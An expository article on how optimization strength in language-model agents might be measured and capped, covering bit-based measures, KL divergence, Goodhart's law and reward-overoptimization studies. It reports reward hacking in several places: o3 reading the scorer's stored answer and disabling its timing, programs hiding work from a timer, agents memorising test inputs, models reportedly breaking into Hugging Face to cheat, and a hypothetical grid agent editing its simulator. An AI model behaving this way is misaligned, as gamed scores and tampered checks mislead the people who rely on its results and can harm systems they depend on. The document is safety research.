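# How to measure optimization strength in language-model agents

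## What is a cap on optimization meant to limit?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reasons, calls tools and reads the results until it stops or something outside stops it. People give such agents goals, such as repairing a program or making it run faster, and optimization strength is the umbrella term for how hard an agent pushes towards its goal. The strength matters because the goal an agent pursues seldom matches exactly what people want, and a hard push towards a slightly wrong goal can do more harm than a gentle one. Several researchers have therefore proposed a cap. The software around the agent counts some quantity, which differs between proposals, and stops the agent or holds it back once the count reaches a set limit.

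Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the purpose of a cap with an AI that is asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while an unlimited one might go on to fill galaxies with pink cars. A modest goal doesn't prevent this. Suppose the AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Because the world is uncertain, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still beats a plan with a 0.999 chance, and there is always a higher probability to aim for. Telling the AI to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance doesn't solve the problem either, since the extreme plans also meet that threshold.

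### The agent loop

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reports a definition he heard at an Anthropic conference: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." Anthropic's developer documentation, *How the agent loop works*, describes the steps. The model receives the task, a description of its tools and the conversation so far. It replies with text, tool requests, or both. The software runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model, which replies again. Each cycle is one turn, or step, and the loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. For example, fixing the failing tests in a file might take four turns. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code, edits it and reruns the tests, and finally reports that they pass.

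Many models also write reasoning tokens before they answer or act. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes, and reasoning tokens are the ones it writes for itself. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Customers using OpenAI's programming interface cannot read these tokens, but they can see how many there were, and they pay for them. A reasoning effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, makes the model write fewer or more.

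Developers can already cap an agent's number of turns, spending or total tokens. Anthropic's software has no limit on turns or spending by default, so the loop runs until the model finishes by itself, which can take a long time on an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase". Developers use these caps mainly to keep down bills and waiting times. A safety cap has a different purpose, so a counter that works for limiting bills and waiting times may not work for safety.

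### Proxy objectives and reward hacking

When strong optimization is dangerous, the flaw is usually in the measure of success. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the standard examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. Each is a proxy objective, the score or instruction that the agent pursues, which only approximates what people want. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way its designers did not intend. It is also commonly called specification gaming, although Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, uses that term for the broader behavior of satisfying the letter of an instruction, and reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the scoring itself.

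METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case of reward hacking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the software had already computed, and returned that answer. It also disabled the software's measurement of real running time, so the program appeared to be almost infinitely fast. o3 did not do this out of ignorance of what the user wanted. When METR's staff asked it ten times whether such a plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

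Asking o3 not to cheat had little effect. On one task it planned to reward hack in 80% of 20 runs, and in 70% when METR added the sentence "Please do not reward hack." Cheating has also extended beyond test programs. Rogero recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and attacked several other victims, apparently to cheat on the tests they had to pass.

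### Effort and power

Optimization effort is the tokens, candidates, steps and time an agent uses to pursue its goal. Optimization power is how unlikely a result at least as good would have been without that effort. The two don't always rise together. "Good" means good by the agent's own goal, so a successful hack of the scoring counts as an achievement. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed expressing the improbability in bits, so that a one-in-a-million result comes to about 20 bits.

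In a companion essay, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled a researcher who wanted to measure an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's view that programmers should count lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced. He would therefore measure intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. A reader replied that measuring optimization power alone has the opposite fault, because if the number of attempts doesn't count against a method, the best method is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option.

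A cap on optimization could limit an agent's effort or its power. Effort is easy to count, but an agent can use thousands of tokens and achieve nothing, or find a damaging shortcut in its first few lines. Power is closer to what people fear, but measuring it requires knowing what would have happened without the agent.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) formalize power in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They start from a probability distribution over states of the world, which describes how things would go by default, and a number k that is zero or more. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of the agent's target never falls, and as k goes to infinity almost all the probability gathers on states that rank near the top on the target. One process that meets these conditions multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)),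 where g(x) is the target's value in that state, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Their theorems concern what happens to human values as k grows, and lead them to favour designs that limit optimization pressure. The theory takes k as given, but k can't be read directly from a real agent, so a cap has to be set on some other quantity.

There are six main candidates.

- Reasoning tokens show how much text the model writes for itself before it answers or acts.
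- The number of candidates searched is how many alternative answers or plans the agent, or the software around it, produces before keeping one.
- Distance from a base model compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference model, usually by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.
- Steps and time show how many turns of the loop the agent takes and how long it runs.
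- The planning horizon is how far into the future the consequences lie that the agent takes into account.
- Outcome extremity is how far out in the range of ordinary results the outcome lies.

Tokens, candidates, steps and time are all forms of effort. Outcome extremity comes closest to measuring power. Distance from a base model and planning horizon don't fit well under either heading. Distance measures how much the behaviour has changed, regardless of the effort it took to change it, and planning horizon concerns which consequences the agent considers when it chooses.

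### An invented example: the timer

We can compare these quantities using a small hypothetical example with made-up numbers. An agent must make a program run faster. It proposes a patch (a change to the code), and a timer scores the result, with shorter measured times scoring better. The people who set the task want a faster program, but the agent pursues the timer reading, which is the proxy objective.

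There are three kinds of patches, and two models propose them at different rates. The base model is the reference, or base policy, and its ordinary behaviour is the starting point.

| Patch | What it does to the program | Timer score | Base model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Nothing | Lowest | 90% | 30% |
| Honest speed-up | Makes it faster | Higher | 9.9% | 60% |
| Tampers with the timer | Nothing | Highest | 0.1% | 10% |

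Tampering gets the best score without making the program any faster. An agent that generated one patch with the base model and submitted it would tamper in one run out of a thousand. With the stronger model, it would tamper in one run out of ten, but it would also produce about six times as many real speed-ups.

Real tasks are similar. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, quotes one from a METR benchmark in which the score is the logarithm of the number of seconds that a training script takes. The resulting model must stay close to a reference model, and the obvious cheat is to copy the reference and skip the training. The invented rates are also plausible. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring attempts, to train a model to write faster programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. The timer measured only the main queue of work on the processor.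 Of 250 programs that the model wrote, 82 moved work into other queues, where it was not timed, producing an apparent overall speed-up of 18 times.

The developers then repaired the timer so that it waited for every queue. When someone has found the flaw, a repair like that is better than any cap. But the developers also say that nobody can anticipate such exploits before training. A cap is meant for flaws that users don't know about, which an agent may well find while working on a new task.

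### Five tests for a measure

*Optimisation Measures*, an August 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, set out formal requirements for a measure of optimization based on an agent's preferences and proved that no measure could meet them all. This is some reason for modesty about finding an ideal measure. The five tests below are different and more practical, since they are for judging whether a measure could be used to set a cap, but they may still conflict with one another.

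When the goal is flawed, more of the quantity should mean more harm. In the timer example, a higher reading should go with a higher chance of tampering. But a quantity can rise while the danger stays the same. *How to measure optimisation power*, another forum post, objects to Yudkowsky's bits on this ground, because they measure how hard a solution was to find, not how good it is. According to the post, there is nothing to fear from an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

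The same number should also mean the same thing across models and tasks, or else every new model needs a new limit. Today's effort settings don't meet this requirement. According to OpenAI's guide, the available levels and the default vary by model, and models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any level, so "medium" does not correspond to a fixed amount of anything. The task matters as much as the model. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs across one large collection of tasks and in every run on one task from another collection, possibly because the model could read the whole scoring program for that task.

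A cap is useful only if its reading arrives before the damage. Stopping an agent when its real results begin to worsen requires somebody to know those results in time. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can compute in advance where the proxy will diverge from the true goal, because nobody can write down the true goal precisely enough. They write about training models, where they would stop early to leave a safety margin. Their argument also applies to an agent at work whenever its actions are hard to undo. A deleted database may be impossible to recover, whereas a false timer reading is easy to correct.

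An agent also should not be able to stay within a cap while optimizing just as hard by another route. Arbital gives an extreme example, in which a mild AI builds a second AI that optimizes hard. Building it might take the first AI little effort, and the result would not be mild in any useful sense. In a more ordinary case, an agent with a tight token limit could write a short script that tries thousands of patches while the model writes nothing. Anthropic's spending cap closes one such route because it also counts money spent on subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. The company's limit on turns is looser, because one turn can contain several tool calls.

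Finally, the cap should allow useful work. A limit of zero would satisfy the other four tests but make the agent useless. In the timer example, nine out of ten patches from the base model do nothing, so a useful agent has to push somewhat beyond the base model's ordinary behaviour. A good measure would leave room for real speed-ups while keeping tampering rare. A tight limit can also waste the tokens it allows. When a model reaches OpenAI's cap on tokens, it may still be reasoning, and the customer then pays for the tokens without getting an answer.

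## Can optimization be measured by how unlikely the outcome was?

Calculating how unlikely an outcome was requires a list of possible outcomes, a ranking of them by the agent's goal, and the probability of each if the agent had not acted, which together form the default distribution. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* either counts the possible outcomes or weights them by an unspecified measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) uses the default distribution instead. This makes the result easy to interpret, because it depends only on the probability that the outcome would have been at least as good if the agent had not acted.

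### The calculation

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best by the agent's goal.
2. Add up the default probabilities of the actual outcome and of every outcome that ties with it or beats it.
3. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of the total.

The optimization power behind an outcome x is −log₂ P(u(y) ≥ u(x)), where y is an outcome drawn from the default distribution and u ranks outcomes from worst to best. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. If there are eight equally likely outcomes, the probability of doing at least as well as the second best is 2/8, so reaching the second best takes two bits.

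In the timer example, suppose the default is the base model's distribution of patches. Of these patches, 9.9% are honest speed-ups and 0.1% tamper with the timer, so 10% score at least as well as an honest speed-up. An honest speed-up therefore counts as about 3.3 bits of optimization. Only 0.1% score as well as tampering, so tampering counts as about 10 bits. A patch that changes nothing counts as zero bits because every patch scores at least as well. A cap at 5 bits would allow the honest speed-ups and rule out the tampering.

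An agent's results vary from run to run, so MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel score an action by its average number of bits. Measured against the base model's default, the stronger model averages about 3.0 bits, and even the base model averages 0.3. Bits also add up across independent tasks. Ten legitimate speed-ups of ten unrelated programs total 33 bits, more than the total for three cases of tampering, so a cap on total bits over a long job could stop an agent just for doing a lot of work.

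### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky wanted to measure intelligence by dividing these bits by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) Yudkowsky conceded that it was "handwaving". He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. An 80-bit result is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, so random search would need about a trillion times as many tries, while the second mind needed only twice the computation. Yudkowsky settled for comparing minds that have the same resources, which ranks them but doesn't give a number.

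Efficiency would be a poor quantity to cap. An agent that finds the tampering patch after ten thousand attempts is less efficient than one that finds it immediately, but it does the same damage to the timer. An agent could also stay under a limit on bits per token by wasting tokens.

### KL divergence

Several of the later proposals use KL divergence. Suppose P and Q are two probability distributions over the same outcomes. Draw an outcome from P, work out how many times likelier it is under P than under Q, and take the logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average over many draws:

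D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

Base-2 logarithms give the divergence in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it can change when their order is reversed. In the timer example, the divergence of the stronger model from the base model is 1.75 bits (1.21 nats), and with the order reversed it is 1.16 bits.

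KL divergence does not depend on any goal. Suppose that one in a thousand of the base model's patches only adds a comment in Latin. A model that always wrote such patches would be about 10 bits from the base model, but its optimization power would be zero because it would get the lowest possible timer score. Developers also use KL divergence to keep a model close to its base model, but here it only measures how far an agent's behavior has moved from the default.

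### Six requirements and what they imply

Information was a vague idea until Claude Shannon showed how to measure it in bits, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped to do the same for optimization. In *Optimisation Measures* they replaced the ranking with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Their measure compares the default distribution with the distribution that an action produces, and they wanted it to meet six formal requirements.

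- **Continuity.** The measure has no sudden jumps as the probabilities or utilities change.
- **Invariance under positive scaling.** Multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference.
- **Invariance under translation.** Adding the same number to every utility makes no difference.
- **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
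- **Strict monotonicity.** An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- **Convex-linearity.** If an agent chooses between two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely it is to choose each.

The two invariance requirements exist because the units and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Alex Altair's proposal in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), adapted to this setting, divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility. Adding 100 to every utility can make that fraction far smaller without changing anyone's preferences.

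The proof begins with convex-linearity, which implies that an action's score is the average of scores attached to individual outcomes. Strict monotonicity then requires those averages to rank actions exactly as expected utility does. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two utility functions that rank every gamble alike can differ only in their units and zero point. So the outcome scores are just the original utilities in new units, and the fourth requirement places the zero at the default expected utility. What remains is

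score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default) / s

where s is a positive unit that may depend on the default and on the utility function. It could be the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes, for example.

A measure can meet all six requirements, but they conflict with a seventh, informal requirement that the measure be interesting and not merely repeat expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow that some subtle choice of s might still be interesting, but they regard their result as moderately strong evidence against that. For an agent pursuing a proxy objective, a measure that repeats expected utility would simply be the average gain in the proxy score, and capping it would cap that gain.

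Yudkowsky's measure meets only the two invariance requirements and convex-linearity. The counterexample to strict monotonicity has three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, each with a default probability of one third. One action guarantees the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3, and it scores 0.58 bits. The other gives an even chance of the worst or the best outcome. Its expected utility is only 2, below the default of 2.33, but it scores 0.79 bits because an outcome as good as the best one is unlikely by default.

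This may be an advantage in a cap, though it looks like a serious fault in a measure of achievement. If the three timer scores are worth 0, 1 and 2 points, the stronger model, which tampers in a tenth of its patches, averages 0.8 points. A model that made an honest speed-up 80% of the time and otherwise changed nothing would also average 0.8. Any measure that meets the continuity and strict monotonicity requirements must give these two models the same score. Yudkowsky's measure gives 3.0 bits to the one that tampers and 2.7 to the one that doesn't, which is a small difference but in the direction a cap needs.

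Utilities are hard to avoid, however. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a ranking alone cannot compare agents whose results depend on chance. For example, a ranking cannot determine whether a guaranteed second place is better than an even chance of first or third. Bits allow such comparisons because they assign a number to every outcome, but the best optimizer is then the agent with the most expected bits. The post concludes that this turns optimization back into maximizing a reward.

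### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant's alternative, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel present, does not satisfy convex-linearity. It measures the smallest change to the default distribution that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the agent did. With KL divergence as the measure of change, the score is the smallest D(p‖q), where p is the default and q is any distribution that does at least as well as the agent. An agent gets no credit for any change beyond this minimum.

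In the timer example with the same points, the full disturbance from the base model to the stronger model is 1.16 bits. The smallest disturbance that also gives an average of 0.8 points is 0.63 bits, so the stronger model scores 0.63. Under the distribution that achieves this minimum, the agent tampers about a third of the time, because moving a little probability to tampering raises the average a lot.

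Garrabrant's original formula gives zero whenever expected utility falls. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added a negative score for that case, whose size is the least disturbance needed to return expected utility to its default level, and proved that the combined measure meets the other five requirements. However, the measure scores distributions and cannot score a single outcome, so an overseer who has watched only one run must estimate what the agent would have done in others to apply it.

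The Garrabrant score does rise sharply when an agent makes an already likely success more certain. Suppose an AI's task is to turn a car pink, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening without the AI. Raising the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 3.3 bits to the AI's Garrabrant score but only about 0.02 bits to its average score on Yudkowsky's measure. Complete certainty would make the Garrabrant score infinite. Capping the score would therefore restrain an agent that keeps looking for slightly more reliable ways to finish a modest task, provided that someone could estimate such small chances of failure.

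### Choosing the default

Both measures depend on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the overseer takes the stronger model's ordinary behaviour as the default. Tampering now has a probability of 10% and scores 3.3 bits, as much as an honest speed-up scored before. This is under the 5-bit cap, so the patch would be allowed even though it is as harmful as before.

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default is "the entire problem". The reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world by your own standards and one that gives you a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but Yudkowsky's measure assigns vastly more power to pressing the first. Difficulty also depends on surroundings, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley but hard in a desert. A person who is perfectly happy watching television at home would also count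 as a powerful optimizer.

One reply is to include the surroundings in the default. If someone with no particular aim would have pressed one of the two buttons at random, pressing the better one counts as one bit of optimization. The reader anticipated this reply and objected that estimating how likely a taco is in each place requires already knowing what makes the task easy or hard, which is close to what the measure was supposed to show.

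That is a good objection to bits as a measure of difficulty, but a cap has a different purpose. If one easy action has enormous consequences, an overseer wants a high reading. A count of tokens or steps would hardly reflect those consequences, since an action such as tampering with a timer may take only one line of code. The overseer should worry more about a dangerous button that models press so often that pressing it scores almost zero bits.

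A reader named Toby made a related objection under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Suppose a program must output ten million identical binary digits. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. A pleasant song in a file of the same length would score less because far more sequences qualify. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at once, and that it would be very hard for something that could only try random sequences and learn whether each had passed. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he had already said that people assume a base level of intelligence and are impressed only by what goes beyond it. A language model can supply that base level. Measured against a base model that can code, the ten million identical digits would score few bits, because the model would probably write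 the short program.

Another worry was that the default exists only in the observer's mind. The more you know about a tidying robot, the less its success surprises you, and the less powerful it seems. The reply was that the default describes what would happen to the room without the robot. If the room had one chance in 2,048 of becoming tidy by itself, tidying it counts as 11 bits of optimization, however confident you are in the robot. You can check this by setting up the same mess twice and leaving the robot out once.

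Developers can run this experiment for a coding agent by giving a base model the same task many times and restoring the files before each run. But the number of runs needed doubles with each additional bit. A 10-bit outcome appears about once in a thousand default runs, and a 20-bit outcome about once in a million. Outside a test environment, developers cannot restore the starting conditions to repeat the task.

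### Counting the trials

The complaint that the measure ignores the number of attempts came up again under *Measuring Optimization Power*, where a critic added that the score seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. The argument resumed in 2012 under *How to measure optimisation power*. Defenders replied that the time and resources a search needs already affect the outcome. For example, if someone is going to destroy an AI after a year and its exhaustive search would take longer, the AI achieves nothing and scores zero. The critic largely accepted this but insisted that somebody has to state the limits, since ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it get different scores. The defenders answered by attaching the score to a whole system, including its code, hardware and available power.

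That settles the definition, but it also means a language model has no single optimization power. A score from a ten-minute test doesn't apply to the same model running overnight with more tools.

Bits are also hard to compare across tasks. Another reader contrasted subtraction with the logic problem of finding values that make a complicated expression true, which has no known method that is fast in general. The tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. Solving either one then counts as the same number of bits, even though subtraction is much easier. Bits also don't measure how good a result is, so a fixed limit in bits might be far too strict for one task and too loose for another.

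### When the goal and the default are both guesses

So far we have assumed that the agent's goal is known. When it isn't, Yudkowsky proposed using some of the evidence to infer what the agent prefers, using those preferences to infer how powerful it is, and then testing both inferences by predicting what happens next. Assuming that the agent has a goal is justified only if it improves the predictions enough.

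Without that test, the measure can assign high optimization power to any outcome. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has odds of about one in a billion, so it would score 30 bits if some mind had wanted that exact sequence. Hanson warned that we can explain any behaviour as optimization of something unless we restrict the preferences we consider. One reader suggested scoring an agent against every possible goal and keeping the highest result, but recognized that everyone would then get a perfect score for ensuring that the laws of physics hold. Yudkowsky's answer is to treat complicated goals as unlikely from the start, and to rely on real preferences staying stable long enough to predict new behaviour.

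The timer example shows how much the guesses matter. The table gives the bits for the same two patches under two possible goals and two possible defaults.

| Assumed default | Assumed goal | Honest speed-up | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Best timer score | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Base model | Faster program | 3.3 | 0 |
| Stronger model | Best timer score | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Stronger model | Faster program | 0.7 | 0 |

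An overseer who assumes that the agent wants a faster program will count tampering as zero bits of optimization, because tampering doesn't make the program faster. So a cap on optimization has to use the goal the agent actually pursues, even when people would prefer a different one. On a task with automatic scoring, a high score is a reasonable guess at that goal. For a request such as "improve this codebase", the overseer may have no good guess and no obvious default.

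Measuring against the right goal may not be enough, because, as Yudkowsky noted, an observer who predicts consequences less well than the agent will underestimate its power. A high score isn't proof of optimization either. One reader pointed out that if any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there isn't one, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects that the measure describes how to draw inferences about a vague kind of process, and so can't be used to track the pace of AI development.

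The overseer must also decide when to measure. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* finds no natural time to do so, because an agent may make things worse before improving them. Waiting for the final outcome would be too late for a cap that has to prevent damage. Yudkowsky described a version that rates a plan by how few possible plans have equal or higher expected utility. The overseer could use it before the agent acts, but only if they already knew what the plan was likely to do.

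## When does pursuing a flawed goal harder do harm?

A cap on optimization strength is useful only when moderate optimization helps people but further optimization eventually does more harm than good. If stronger optimization always brought people more of what they wanted, a cap would only reduce the benefit. If even weak optimization did harm, the agent shouldn't run at all.

### Four ways a measure can fail

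According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional failure comes from random error. The score equals true quality plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If the timer in our example were merely imprecise, the patch with the best reading would be partly fast and partly lucky, but it would still be the best bet. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) implies that quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score. The gap between score and quality widens as the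 agent pushes harder, but quality keeps rising, so limiting how hard it pushes doesn't help. Heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are fairly common, is an exception. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that such noise can make harder selection useless or harmful.

Extremal failure happens when a measure works in the ordinary range but fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings predict storm damage only up to that wind speed. An agent that pushes for extreme scores will tend to end up where the measure no longer works. *Embedded Agency* adds that the shift from working to failing can be sharp and come with little warning.

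In causal failure, the act of raising the score breaks the link between the score and the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them, but the pupils haven't learned any more. Tampering with the timer is another example.

Adversarial failure occurs when someone with different aims exploits a flawed goal. In a story about colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, an AI agent rewarded for its score can raise that score in ways its developers didn't intend.

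The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional category isn't really what Goodhart's law was about. The second objection matters here because ordinary regressional error is no reason to restrain an agent, whereas extremal failure is the clearest reason. Causal and adversarial failures also get worse with optimization strength, but they do so because the agent becomes better able to find an exploit, and a capable agent may find one with hardly any effort.

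### True quality rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, they used a reward model (a network that scores answers) with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N, which means drawing N answers and keeping the one that scores highest. As they did so, they tracked the gold score, which they did not optimize directly.

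The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α represents the early benefit and β the damage that builds up later. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

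Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a better proxy could be optimized harder before results got worse. The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, though only those two sizes were tried. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal failure, since ordinary noise can't make the curve turn down. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, so the curves may not hold for models that can.

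### Sudden changes in behaviour

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the ability of agents trained on flawed proxies and scored them on the true objective. They wrote nine proxies across four simulations: road traffic, a city's COVID response, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly changed the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As checks, they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

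With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true objective. In four of those cases, the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour. In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so traffic on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

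A good correlation between the proxy and the goal didn't prevent agents from exploiting the proxy, since the two were positively correlated in most of the simulations, even in the agents that exploited it. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

Larger networks did not always do worse on the true goal. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and also earned more points in the real game. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only if the patient cares about cost.

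### Evidence since 2022

The overoptimization curve also appears in training methods that use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far developers can safely optimize a proxy trained on a given amount of data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence. K should therefore grow with log M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence.

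The test of this rule used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score followed √(log M) closely, although plain log M fitted about as well in some settings. The rule is the closest thing to a method for setting a limit, but it applies to proxies trained on comparisons, so it doesn't provide a limit for an agent told to "improve this codebase".

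In programming tasks, the fall can be much steeper. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on contest problems using a test program with three exploitable flaws. The models' average score on these flawed tests rose to 0.86, while their score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around training step 100 and then fell to 0.12. On a sorting task, for example, the model at first sorted the list but later returned an object that counts as equal to anything.

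Unlike the traffic simulation, the experiment by Beigi and colleagues gave some warning. At each stage, they asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might get past them. The model became good at answering these questions before it began cheating often, and its answers predicted how much it would cheat later.

Other results show that a flawed proxy doesn't always lead to cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning, and most of the models could still benefit from the training. But after imitation training on about 15,600 examples, only 1.2% of which showed cheating, most of the models that had resisted began to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found substantially more reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3, its sibling without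 the same reinforcement learning, on identical tasks.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend to Pan and colleagues. It gave coding agents 30 large projects, such as a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests checked that the features worked together. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. *SpecBench* counts this gap as reward hacking. In one blatant case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But the gap also includes programs by models that tried honestly and couldn't make the parts fit together. A stronger model, like the one in the timer example, can do the real job more often, so it has less need of shortcuts even if it's better at finding them.

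### A theorem about fixed goals

Most of these failures did little damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when a flawed goal would lead to a disaster. It considers goals that score only outcomes, not how the agent reaches them.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its goal is to minimize power outages while keeping the code passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages fall, but a catastrophic blackout becomes much more likely. An incompetent agent would be safer, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted.

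Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. V₀ is the best average value an agent can achieve knowing nothing about the world or about what people want. For the grid, it's roughly the value of letting the staff carry on as before. V̄ is the value people get when a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to their wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be close to zero. They then choose a safety threshold V† between the two baselines, and performance counts as catastrophic if its average value is below V†. This definition is broad, because if V† is close to V₀, even a result slightly worse than the status quo counts as a catastrophe.

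Their first theorem gives the least information that a proxy must carry about people's true preferences for a perfect optimizer to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The number p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the worlds it might face. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the value behind V̄. The agent goes down its list of outcomes, best score first, and takes the first one it can reach. Because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be reachable, the proxy has to be right about roughly the top 1/p outcomes on the list, and each one requires D bits.

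In an invented example where V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so the developers would need at least 4 million choices, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for their coding agent because they suppose that describing one outcome takes terabytes. But D depends on how hard it is to identify any safe outcome, which takes far fewer bits if many outcomes are safe.

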